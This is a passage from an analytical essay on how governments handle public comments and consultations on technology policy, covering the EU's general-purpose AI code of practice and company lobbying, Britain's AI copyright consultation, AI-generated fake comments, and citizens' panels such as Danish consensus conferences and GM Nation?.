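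Governments have started to use software to sort consultation replies. The British government's tool, Consult, groups replies into themes for officials to check. The Scottish government first used it in 2025, on a consultation about cosmetic procedures that had drawn more than 2,000 replies. Measuring how often the software and officials assign the same theme is a sensible test of sorting, but it would not show whether both had missed the same flaw in the draft.

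#### Comments that no person wrote

Software can also write the comments. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used a language model to generate 1,001 comments on Idaho's plans for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. He submitted them through the federal website and then told the government, which set them aside. They made up more than half of all the comments. People he asked to tell them from human ones did no better than chance.

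The models of 2019 were crude by today's standards. A current model could word every letter differently, so software that looks for copies would miss them. For an official looking for errors, this mostly affects *r*, because real reports are harder to find among thousands of generated ones. But the same models can help a small firm or a rejected job applicant read a long draft and explain clearly what is wrong with it. An official should check such a comment as carefully as any other, because using a model to describe a flaw doesn't make the flaw less real.

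### Who has to reply

American law gives officials a strong reason to find the important comments. When an agency makes a binding rule through notice and comment, courts require it to respond to significant comments, roughly those that raise a point that would call for a change if true. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused a plan to limit air pollution that drifts across state lines. Commenters had asked whether the limits would still make sense if some states dropped out, and the Court held 5–4 that the EPA had probably not given a reasoned answer. The dissenting justices doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly enough to require an answer.

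The threat of losing in court raises *r* because somebody has to look for comments that could get the rule overturned. It also encourages the defensive replies that Love found.

The EU has no equivalent duty. Its treaties require the Commission to consult widely, and under the 2021 Better Regulation guidelines, the Commission's departments should summarise the replies to public consultations and explain how they used them. But a court won't normally strike down a measure because the Commission overlooked a commenter's argument. The AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines but not to answer the people it consults about them.

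The contrast is weaker for guidance than for binding rules. American agencies can usually issue interpretations of a law without inviting comments, and the guidelines on AI systems and banned practices aren't binding, so the Commission did more than an American agency would have had to. But although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, companies will rely on the guidelines when deciding whether the Act applies to them, so an error can still do harm.

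British courts require a public body that consults to do so while its plans are still at a formative stage, to give people enough information and time to respond, and to conscientiously take the results into account. The body may favour one option from the start if it is willing to change its mind, and it doesn't have to answer every significant comment.

### California and Britain

Legal duties don't fully explain how governments respond. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models and asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. The group published a draft report in March 2025, invited comments for about three weeks and received more than 60 submissions. It released the final version in June, with an account of what it had changed. The report was only advice, and the group did not have to defend it in court.

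An account of this kind shows readers where the text changed and lets commenters see whether their points were taken up. Readers still have to work out which changes corrected errors and which were concessions, and some changes will have had nothing to do with the comments. For example, the group noted in the final report that evidence of certain dangers, including AI helping people make weapons, had grown since March, but it could have learned this from AI companies' own publications.

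This group was probably less tempted than a ministry to make concessions, because its members didn't need anyone's vote. State legislators drew on the report for a transparency law for frontier AI developers, which Newsom signed in September 2025. An error that commenters removed in the spring therefore could not mislead the legislators.

Britain's consultation on copyright and AI drew a much larger and angrier response. It ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and received more than 11,500 replies. The government set out four options and said it preferred the one that would let developers train AI models on copyrighted works unless the owners had reserved their rights, which critics called an opt-out. According to the government's December 2025 progress report, 3 per cent of those who answered the online survey supported this option, and 88 per cent wanted developers to need a licence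 in every case. In March 2026 the government announced that it no longer had a preferred option.

It is harder to say why the government withdrew the plan. It wanted owners to keep control of their work, but commenters objected that an opt-out couldn't achieve this, because copies of a song or photograph spread to websites where the owner can't reserve any rights. If that argument persuaded ministers, the withdrawal corrected an error. But musicians, authors and newspapers had also campaigned loudly against the plan, and the House of Lords had repeatedly voted to amend a data bill in protest. The government might have retreated to stop the argument without having learned anything new about opt-outs, which would make the withdrawal a concession.

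Both probably contributed, and the public record doesn't show what ministers would have done if they had received the technical objections without the campaign. The government dropped its preference but didn't commit to compulsory licences, which most respondents wanted.

The 88 per cent deserves some weight on how to divide the benefits of AI between the people who made the works and the companies that train on them, which is a question of values. It can't show that the opt-out was unworkable, and it doesn't represent the British public, since people with a stake in copyright were far more likely to reply.

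## Drafting a code with the companies it will govern

Opponents of Britain's copyright plan could campaign against it, but ministers could go ahead without their agreement. AI companies were in a stronger position when the EU wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Because the code is voluntary, they could help write it and then refuse to sign. So when the drafters changed a clause that a company disliked, they may have done so because they recognised a sound objection, the third condition for a correction (*v*), or because they wanted the company's signature.

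### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

In September 2024, the Commission appointed 13 outside experts to write the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with "systemic risks", the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. The AI Office chose the experts partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome. Their text still needed approval from the Commission and the member states' AI Board.

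About 1,000 participants joined the process. The opening statement of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to an initial consultation, 354 on the first draft of November 2024 and 336 on the second draft of December. The third draft followed in March 2025. The final code came out on 10 July, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

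This process had clear advantages over the consultations on the Commission's first guidelines. Participants saw three successive texts, so they could report errors that an earlier revision had introduced. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also includes notes in which the chairs explain many of their changes and describe the comments that prompted them.

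Some of those notes record corrections. The first draft was inconsistent about whether companies had to report near misses, so the chairs made reporting them an "encouraged" action. They also rewrote the rules on who within a company is responsible for risk, because the earlier wording did not suit companies without a separate board and executive. Neither change required anyone to give up much, and readers can check both problems against the text.

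But the chairs had only about 15 weekdays to deal with 354 submissions, or 24 a day, between the 28 November deadline for comments on the first draft and the release of the second draft on 19 December. They warned that where a clause had not changed, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". An unchanged clause at that stage was therefore not evidence that the chairs had rejected the objections to it.

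### The companies' workshops

Besides the surveys and working groups, the chairs held separate workshops for companies that develop general-purpose models. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, focuses mainly on these workshops and draws on leaked lobbying papers and interviews with participants.

The investigators found 15 American companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half of the total. The list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, and European developers such as Mistral AI. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. According to the investigators' sources, the organisers did not circulate the minutes despite committing to do so. Civil society organisations got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and a participant from the free-expression group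 Article 19 said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

In the ordinary working groups, participants submitted questions through an online tool and voted for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. This format is reasonable for a meeting of several hundred people, but it is poor at finding errors because few people will vote for a question about a flaw that only one of them has noticed.

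Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to accept, since the chairs themselves listed the provider workshops among the main features of the process. Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google was right about the number of participants, but the developers could speak to the drafters directly and most of the others could not.

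There is a good case for such workshops, because only a developer could tell the chairs how long its safety tests take, which of them give unreliable results and who inside the company can stop a release. In a meeting, the chairs could also ask follow-up questions, which should help them tell a real difficulty from an excuse. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, in which the AI Office gave developers direct access but also included civil society, which the Act did not require.

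The case for private workshops is weaker. If a developer tells the chairs that a test takes six months, an independent evaluator who has done it in six weeks can correct the claim only if they hear about it. Published minutes, with trade secrets removed, would have let evaluators make such corrections. The chairs' published notes include what "providers" wanted, but they don't show which facts came from the workshops and which from the surveys, so we can't tell how many errors the workshops helped to correct.

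Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) adds that some people who praised the process as inclusive still found it too fast and too technical to follow easily. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) calls the procedures flawed. The council's secretary general told the investigators that she had asked for a list of participants but did not receive one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up later to find allies.

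### Who summarised the comments

The AI Office hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the process. CEPS also analysed the replies on the Commission's guidelines. According to the investigators' sources, the three contractors organised meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. They could therefore affect whether an error report reached a chair (*r*), though they did not decide what to do about it.

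Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had links to companies that the code would govern. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells services based on the big developers' models. CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, which pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

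Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about Wavestone and Intellera. They argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules, and that its own tender had excluded conflicting interests. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, was more cautious, saying that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion, but that the arrangement might still be politically problematic.

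The complaint has no publicly reported outcome. It is not among the three open inquiries on AI listed in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, which suggests it had either ended by then or never become an inquiry. Any ruling would concern the contract, not the comments. Finding out whether the contractors filtered the input would require comparing a sample of submissions with the summaries the chairs received.

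### What a signature is worth

The companies had bargaining power because signing the code is voluntary. Under the AI Act, a provider can sign the code and use it to demonstrate compliance, or it can comply in some other way and show that its methods are adequate. Signing saves a company work, but it also helps the Commission, because a code that no major developer signed would have looked like a failure.

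Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that some people in the EU had made the big companies' signatures "the currency of the Code’s success", which let the companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. Nemitz had been a senior Commission official, and Oueslati worked on the code's subject at a think tank. They also say that near the end of drafting, leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest version. If so, other participants could not report errors in the changes those companies requested.

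Suppose a large developer threatens not to sign the code because of one clause. The Commission values the signature at 10 points and the clause at 2, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the developer will refuse. Keeping the clause would then lose 3 points on average, more than the clause is worth, so the Commission should drop it. It should keep the clause only if it thinks the chance of a refusal is below 20 per cent. If a small developer whose signature is worth 1 point made the same threat, the Commission should keep the clause even if it was certain that the developer would refuse.

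This calculation leaves out whether the clause contains an error. Unless the drafters also ask who is right, companies with valuable signatures will get their way regardless of how good their arguments are, and other companies won't.

The threat may be a bluff. If complying through the code would cost a developer €12 million and complying in another way would cost €15 million, the developer would save €3 million by signing, but it can still say that it might refuse. The Commission can't check whether the threat is real, just as it can't check how much time the developer in the earlier example needs.

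The Commission can, however, make refusal less attractive. The Act lets it approve a code and give it general validity in the EU, and Nemitz and Oueslati urged it to consider doing so even if companies didn't sign, perhaps with a stricter text. More speculatively, they also expected refusal to count against companies in American courts, where a judge might treat it as a lack of reasonable care.

A threat not to sign also works only while the company might still change its mind. Nemitz and Oueslati write that Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign. If the decision was final, the drafters had nothing to gain by pleasing Meta. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, which is a much better bargaining position. Google only cast doubt on whether it would take part.

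The American government also wrote to the Commission to object to the code, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had already promised that it would not create "any extra burden". Even if no company had threatened anything, the chairs may have expected the Commission to reject a demanding text, which would have lowered their freedom to change it in one direction (*c*). One civil society representative told the investigators that the companies would probably not get everything, "but enough to get them to sign". That would be a concession, but the representative was predicting the final text, not describing how the chairs made their decisions.

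### Three clauses, four versions

Three provisions attracted strong and opposing comments. The table follows each of them from the first draft to the final code.

| | Large-scale illegal discrimination | Copyright checks on data from third parties | Evaluation by outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Listed as a systemic risk | "Reasonable" due diligence before signing a contract | Independent assessment before and after release |
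| Second draft, December 2024 | Listed as a systemic risk, with exceptions | Seek assurances, test their plausibility, sample some datasets | Required before release for certain risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Moved to an optional list | Ask whether the supplier's crawlers obeyed websites' instructions | Required before release unless the model counts as sufficiently safe |
| Final code, July 2025 | Not a named risk, but companies must consider risks to fundamental rights | No check | Required, with exceptions |

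The drafters published reasons for some of these changes, and the reasons are much better for outside evaluation than for copyright.

#### Discrimination

The first draft's list of systemic risks included large-scale discrimination, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*. In the second draft, the chairs kept it on the compulsory list, alongside cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of human oversight. Their examples were many organisations using models to make important decisions about people, or building products on a model and passing on its biases. They added that the category did not cover lawful free expression or deliberate misuse.

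Google and Microsoft asked for the assessment of discrimination risks to become optional, using identical wording in papers they gave to member states' governments. A drafter looking for errors would learn no more from both papers than from one, but the repetition matters more to a drafter worried about approval because those governments sit on the AI Board.

The third draft of the code required companies to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities". The drafters' published reason was that other laws dealt with discrimination better, according to *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) by CDT, a digital rights organisation that now provides a co-chair of the AI Act's Advisory Forum.

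A respectable legal argument supports the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A small, old model can also reject job applicants unfairly, so discrimination may not fit the definition. If that is right, the second draft contained a legal flaw and the chairs corrected it.

CDT thinks this reading is too narrow. The Act's definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and its preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks these models pose. Weak models can produce manipulative propaganda too, yet manipulation stayed on the compulsory list. The chairs had also printed the definition in the second draft in December, included it among the considerations they used to select risks, and still selected discrimination.

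The published reason doesn't show whether the change was a correction or a concession. Another law may deal better with a problem without the draft having misread the Act, and an overlap between two laws doesn't usually defeat the aim of either. An employer who uses a biased model to rank applicants may break equality law, but the developer is often the only one who can find the bias before hundreds of employers use the model. The change should therefore count as unclear. Notes showing that the chairs doubted the definition before the companies' papers arrived would point to a correction, and a message from a government passing on those papers would point to a concession.

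The final code partly reversed the change. It names four risks that every signatory must assess, and discrimination isn't one of them, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Civil society groups had written to Virkkunen about the third draft, as had eight current and former members of the European Parliament. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* credits the drafters with taking such feedback into account. This reversal is more plausibly a correction, because critics had pointed to the words "fundamental rights" in the Act. But it also responded to powerful politicians, so the record is again consistent with both explanations.

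The dispute also raised the question of whether the drafters should have been making this decision at all. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office said that the meaning of systemic risk has to be the same for all providers, including those that don't sign, and that the list might belong in its own guidelines. Companies complained that the drafts went beyond the Act, while CDT complained that the third draft fell short of it. COMMUNIA (2024), which campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, objected that one of the first draft's copyright measures had no legal basis. Appointed experts can't settle such disagreements with authority, because only the courts can say what the Act means, so they have a reason to prefer the wording that the fewest powerful people will challenge.

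#### Data from third parties

Developers train models partly on datasets that others collected. The first draft asked signatories to do "reasonable copyright due diligence" before contracting for such data, and encouraged them to ask suppliers how they had respected copyright owners' wishes.

The second draft was more specific. For private datasets, companies would seek assurances about the copyright status of the contents and whether the supplier had lawful access to them, then consider whether those assurances were plausible. Where they lacked sufficient assurances, especially for public datasets, they would examine a description of the dataset and some random samples, but would not have to check each work.

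Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would require them to "demonstrate proof of compliance" and would "reverse the burden of proof". Copyright owners wanted more disclosure because they often can't find out whether a developer has used their work. One participant from a nonprofit said the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

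The third draft narrowed the check to whether the supplier's crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, had followed robots.txt, a file listing the pages a website's owner doesn't want crawlers to visit. Companies would make reasonable efforts to find this out.

The new check had an obvious flaw. If a pirate website offers a million stolen novels and its robots.txt file allows every crawler, a supplier that copies the site has followed the file's instructions, and a developer that buys the collection can pass the check. The novelists had no chance to object because they don't control the website. British commenters raised much the same problem with their government's opt-out plan. If the clause was meant to keep unlawfully copied work out of training data, the third draft arguably added an error.

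The chairs did not explain why they had reduced the check. In an introductory note to the copyright section of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that the section kept the "core elements" of the earlier drafts in a simpler and clearer form. The final code dropped the check. The law firm William Fry points out in *EU Publishes Final Draft of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that unlawful content can still enter training data through third parties. Signatories are still bound by copyright law, and copyright owners can still sue them.

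The companies may have had a sound practical point, since a sample of web pages doesn't come with a list of owners and a developer may be unable to tell a licensed photograph from a stolen one. That would justify changing the method of checking, but it doesn't explain why the final code doesn't include one. The complaint about the burden of proof was even weaker, because making reasonable efforts to check a supplier doesn't change who has to prove what in court.

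This case is the most likely of the three to have been a concession. The companies whose signatures mattered most wanted the change, the drafters published no reason for it, and the final clause serves its purpose less well than the draft did. But no public document shows that the chairs changed the clause to get signatures.

*Coded for Privileged Access* overstates the retreat on one point. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl write that a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The third draft contains both the ban and the duty. Companies still had to prohibit infringing uses in their terms and conditions, unless they released the model under an open-source licence. The chairs did soften a separate duty to stop models from memorising and reproducing works, changing "best efforts" to "reasonable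 efforts". The campaigners' general account of the copyright section holds up, but the mistake shows why it is worth checking a lobbying group's summary against the drafts before relying on it.

#### Outside evaluation

The AI Act does not require companies to use independent experts, but the first draft of the code brought in independent assessment.

Commenters disagreed about the measure on outside assessment, and the chairs published an unusually good account of the disagreement. Some wanted stricter requirements, others wanted assessment to be entirely voluntary, and everyone wanted to know who would qualify as an assessor. Developers said that few qualified assessors existed, that assessment might be unnecessary and burdensome, and that the measure could become a system of official approval before release.

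The chairs then made several changes, which belong in different classes:

- They listed the qualifications that assessors need, such as expertise in the risk concerned and independence from the developer. This was a correction, because the first draft was ambiguous and commenters on all sides had said so.
- They let a company rely on its own assessment if it had searched in good faith and found nobody qualified. This was probably a correction as well. A company can't obey a rule that requires it to hire people who don't exist.
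- They made clear that a company could disagree with an assessor's advice, provided that it recorded the disagreement. This answered the fear of an approval system.
- They limited compulsory assessment before release to two situations: the company could not show that the model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. This could be a sensible way to save scarce assessors for the models that need them, or a compromise between two camps. The chairs called it a way "to address these concerns", which fits either.

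Developers are well placed to report a shortage of assessors, since they try to hire them. Others can also check this claim, unlike one about the length of a secret internal test. The assessors would know how many of them there are, and their interest is the opposite of the developers', because a strict rule would bring them business.

The third draft and the final code kept the requirement for outside assessment before release, although developers had wanted it to be voluntary. Both versions made exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search early but find no qualified evaluator. Partnership on AI welcomed the result but wanted more detail, including stronger legal protection for evaluators.

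This case counts against the claim that the companies simply dictated the code. The chairs published an explanation of who had asked for what, so readers can separate the corrections from the compromises here, though not in the copyright clause.

### Other scores for the same code

Participants' accounts of their own success vary widely. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that joined all four working groups, says the final code reflects most of its recommendations. Its partners include several of the large AI companies, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether they had too much influence. A match between the code and its recommendations also doesn't show that it changed the code. A drafter might have included the same provisions without reading its submissions, and some of its recommendations were to keep what was already in the draft.

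Developers did not see themselves as the winners. Hugging Face hosts open AI models and was on the workshop list. Its comments, *EU AI Act*, praise parts of the third draft but object to its selection of systemic risks, which the company had criticised since the first draft. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, welcomes the improvements to the transparency section but calls other provisions overly complex, inflexible and beyond what the Act requires. Companies have a strong incentive to keep complaining until the text is final, so their complaints are weak evidence of how much they had already gained.

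One large change is hard to count in favor of either side. The second draft included numerical performance indicators, and the third removed them all. Some were weak, such as one that measured the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level. Its target was 100 per cent, which a company could reach with badly defined levels. Removing such an indicator loses little and might prevent a false impression of safety. But the chairs also removed useful indicators, such as one giving outside assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a request, and wrote that they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead.

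### Who signed

By the time the rules took effect in August 2025, about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

The signatures are weak evidence that the companies thought the code was right, though the Commission could present them as an endorsement. Google announced that it would sign while warning that the code and the Act might slow the development of AI in Europe. A company that finds the code less burdensome than the alternative will sign it even if it considers the text full of mistakes. Signing also brought a grace period, since the AI Office promised that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in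 good faith.

A refusal to sign also does not show that the text was bad. Meta had taken its position months before the final version existed, and both its decision and Google's depended on costs and politics as well as on the wording.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models by demanding documents, testing models itself and requesting corrective measures. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from the questions that the office expects companies to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm represents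 providers, so he has seen how the office deals with them.

If he is right, the code now matters to companies that never signed it. Meta can choose its own methods, but the office will compare the results with a text that Meta's competitors helped to negotiate. The same is true for a small developer that was not invited to the workshops. A concession in the code can lower the standard for everyone, and an error can cause problems for companies that had no part in drafting the code.

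Signatories have started to document what they do. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, describes how OpenAI matched its practices to the code in the days before enforcement began. But the AI Office still depends heavily on the companies' judgement. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of these choices so the office can compare them without telling companies which to make.

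#### Errors that survived

Applying the code has exposed problems that remained after three rounds of comments. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret Commitment 8, which requires companies to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and checks risks. It finds that the measure defining these responsibilities most needs clarification, and it offers companies a detailed checklist.

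The chairs had rewritten an earlier version of this commitment to suit companies with different structures. That made it more flexible, but a rule flexible enough for every company may leave each of them unsure what to do. The commenters who asked for flexibility would have had little reason to complain. The ambiguity might have been found sooner if a few companies had tried to fill in the four roles before July 2025. The Commission is now asking organisations to do a similar trial with its draft assessment form.

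A second possible error concerns energy. The Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy used to develop a model. On 19 February 2026, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a member of the European Parliament complained that the code allows exemptions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). The Ombudsman then asked the Commission to clarify the matter. If the complaint is right, a company could follow the code and still break the law the code is supposed to help it obey. Anyone could have found such a conflict by comparing the two texts, without access to developers' secrets.

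Perhaps someone did report it and the drafters disagreed. The chairs' notes on the second draft would have been the natural place to check, but no comparable notes explain every change to the final code. The final code also went through no further public survey. The chairs received the last written comments in March and then worked in private until July. If an error was introduced in those months, the public had almost no chance to report it before publication.

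### The code on AI-generated content

In November 2025, the Commission began work on a second code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The process again used independent chairs, written comments and successive drafts, and differed mainly in how the Commission divided the participants. The first code's groups worked on topics such as copyright and risk assessment, while the second code had one group on the duties of companies whose systems generate content and another on the duties of those who publish it, such as media organisations.

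The participants' interests also differ more than those of the model developers did. A company that makes image generators may want a mark that is cheap to add, a newspaper may want one that survives editing, and a human rights group such as WITNESS may worry that a mark will identify the person who filmed an abuse. Each has a reason to expose weaknesses in the others' proposals, so a convenient but false claim is less likely to go unchallenged. The demands on signatories changed accordingly, from managing risks inside a few laboratories to adding marks and labels that outsiders can inspect. If a watermark disappears when someone crops a picture, a researcher can demonstrate it in a minute, and drafters can judge the result without knowing which companies' decisions to sign depend on it.

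## What panels of ordinary citizens change

Companies, newspapers and human rights groups all have something to gain or lose from a code on AI-generated content. The organisers of a citizens' panel look for people without such a stake. A retired prison officer or a part-time actor has no AI product to defend or members to please, so others have little reason to suspect their motives. But panellists usually know little about the subject at first, so somebody has to teach them, and whoever does can influence what they conclude.

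### The Danish model

Many panels on technology follow the model of the consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology first held in 1987. Denmark's parliament had set up the board to assess technologies and support public debate about them. The idea came from the US National Institutes of Health, which from 1977 had gathered medical experts to settle disputes such as one over breast cancer screening. Guston (1998) explains in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* that the Danes replaced the experts with ordinary citizens and extended the method to technology in general.

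Marris and Joly (1999), in *Between Consensus and Citizens*, and a more recent evaluation, *The Danish Consensus Conference*, describe most of the steps:

1. A committee defines the subject and recruits 12 to 16 lay people, traditionally by advertising for volunteers.
2. The panel spends two weekends learning about the subject, drafts its questions and chooses experts from a list that the committee provides.
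3. At a public conference, the panel questions the experts for two days.
4. The panel withdraws for about 24 hours to write a report that all its members can accept.
5. The experts may correct factual mistakes in the report but not its opinions. The organisers then send it to parliament and the press.

Factual corrections therefore pass from the experts to the public, the reverse of what happens in a comment period.

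The first conference dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture, and parliament later decided not to fund work on animals in a research programme. Guston reports that an evaluator also traced legislation to the 1989 conference on the human genome. Members of parliament might have made the same decisions anyway, but they at least had a reason to read the reports, because they had created the body that produced them.

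### How to judge a panel

In 2000, the psychologists Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer proposed nine criteria for judging public participation. Five concern whether the public could accept the exercise: participants should be representative, the organisers independent, the timing early, the influence on policy real and the process transparent. The other four concern how well it runs: participants should have the resources they need, a clear task and a structured way of reaching decisions, and the exercise should be worth its cost. Rowe et al. (2008), in *Analysis of a normative framework*, note that few evaluations exist and describe how they turned criteria like these into instruments for evaluating a real debate.

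None of the nine criteria measures whether the decision improved, so a well-run panel could score full marks even if it persuaded a ministry to adopt an unworkable rule.

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, asks whether a consultation "opens up" a decision or "closes it down". Suppose a health ministry asks a panel which of two AI systems hospitals should buy for reading scans. If the panel answers "the second", it closes the decision down and gives the ministry a justification for buying that system. The panel could instead open the decision up by answering that the second is better if speed matters most and the first is better if missed cancers matter most, and by asking why the ministry has not considered hiring more radiologists. That answer is less convenient, but it shows the ministry what its choice depends on and adds an option.

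A ministry eventually has to choose, so narrowing the options is acceptable in itself. It becomes a problem when the ministry leaves out a good option and then cites the panel's choice among the rest as public support.

### The first American panel

The first American consensus conference, on telecommunications and the future of democracy, took place near Boston in April 1997. Volunteers found nine of the fifteen panellists by calling about 1,000 random telephone numbers, and staff found the other six through posters and community groups. Each panellist received $100 a day for seven days. The panel heard 16 experts and wrote a four-page statement. The exercise cost about $64,000.

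Guston watched the public sessions, and seven to nine months later his students interviewed 37 people, including 14 of the panellists and most of the experts and organisers. None could name a decision the panel had affected. The organisers mainly wanted to find out whether the method would work in America. The panellists also chose their own sub-topics and passed over the ones officials were about to decide. Congress had rewritten telecommunications law the year before, and the remaining decisions were much narrower than the panel's recommendations.

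Nine of the 14 panellists said they had learned "a lot" or "some" about telecommunications, and 12 said they understood the country's technological issues better or differently, but only four felt more able to influence policy. Of the 20 experts and organisers interviewed, three learned something about telecommunications and 11 about citizen participation, mainly that ordinary people can reason about complicated policy. Most already supported more participation, so they may have been easy to convince.

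The panel had hardly any effect on public debate. A snowstorm kept a New York Times reporter away, and the Boston Globe and local television mostly covered the novelty of asking lay people. An earlier British consensus conference had produced 128 press reports, with the help of a full-time press officer and 18 months of preparation.

Guston thought the panel had succeeded as a demonstration, but he warned that running more panels without trying to influence anything would be "a cruel hoax on the participants".

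### GM Nation?

Britain's 2003 debate on genetically modified (GM) crops was far larger, and it combined an open call with recruited groups. The Open University counts six regional debates, between 400 and 700 further meetings and about 37,000 feedback forms. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, who evaluated the debate independently, report in *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (2006) that the government promised to take the public's views into account along with those of its expert advisers.

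The meetings were open to anyone, so they were likely to attract people who already had strong views. To check for this, the organisers recruited 77 people who had not been active on the issue. These recruits formed ten groups, which each met twice, two weeks apart, and looked into the subject in between.

More than half of the feedback forms rejected GM crops in all circumstances. The recruited people started out less certain and more willing to see benefits, for example in medicine, but they became more worried about the risks as they learned more. The debate's steering board concluded that people's attitudes harden as they engage with the subject. The evidence for this is weak, because there were only 77 recruited people and no comparison group, and the hostility to GM food in much of the British press could also have influenced them.

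The evaluators also surveyed about 1,360 people. A little over a third opposed GM food, about one in eight supported it, and the largest group took neither side. The open meetings had therefore shown correctly that few people were keen on GM food but had exaggerated how many flatly rejected it. A minister who had only the forms could have seriously misjudged public opinion, and the recruited groups gave some warning of this.

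In March 2004, the government refused to approve the growing of GM beet and oilseed rape but accepted one GM maize with conditions. It based this decision mainly on field trials, published after the debate had ended, in which the way farmers managed the beet and rape had harmed wildlife. The maize's developer soon abandoned it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The debate does not seem to have decided the fate of any crop, although public hostility may have made ministers more cautious.

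New Statesman (2003) reported that the debate on GM crops cost £500,000 and called it flawed as a consultation. But the debate got thousands of people talking about GM crops, far more than the Boston panel got talking about telecommunications.

### Two ways to fetch an asteroid

NASA asked for public views on a technical choice it was about to make. The agency planned to bring part or all of an asteroid into orbit around the moon so that astronauts could visit it. A robotic spacecraft would either capture a whole asteroid about 10 metres across (option A) or collect a boulder from an asteroid ten times as large (option B).

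In November 2014, a network of universities, museums and think tanks held a day-long forum in Phoenix and another in Boston. Nearly 100 people came to the Phoenix forum, and a similar number came to the Boston one. The organisers paid participants $100 each and tried to exclude people with links to the space industry. Groups of about eight watched short videos, discussed each topic with a facilitator and gave reasons for their choices.

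The participants preferred option B by three to one, mainly because it could help develop ways of protecting the Earth from asteroids. NASA's leaders received the first results in December and chose option B in March 2015. Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues completed the final report, *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (2015), in August, so it could not have affected the choice.

The forums' early results may have influenced NASA's decision. In Issues in Science and Technology's *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, people who worked on the forums recall that public views were not among the formal criteria. But Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, who had expected people to choose option B because he considered it more logical, thought that public support was perhaps what "pushed it over the threshold". If he is right, the forums gave NASA more confidence in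 an option that some of its officials already favoured, which is closer to endorsement than to correction.

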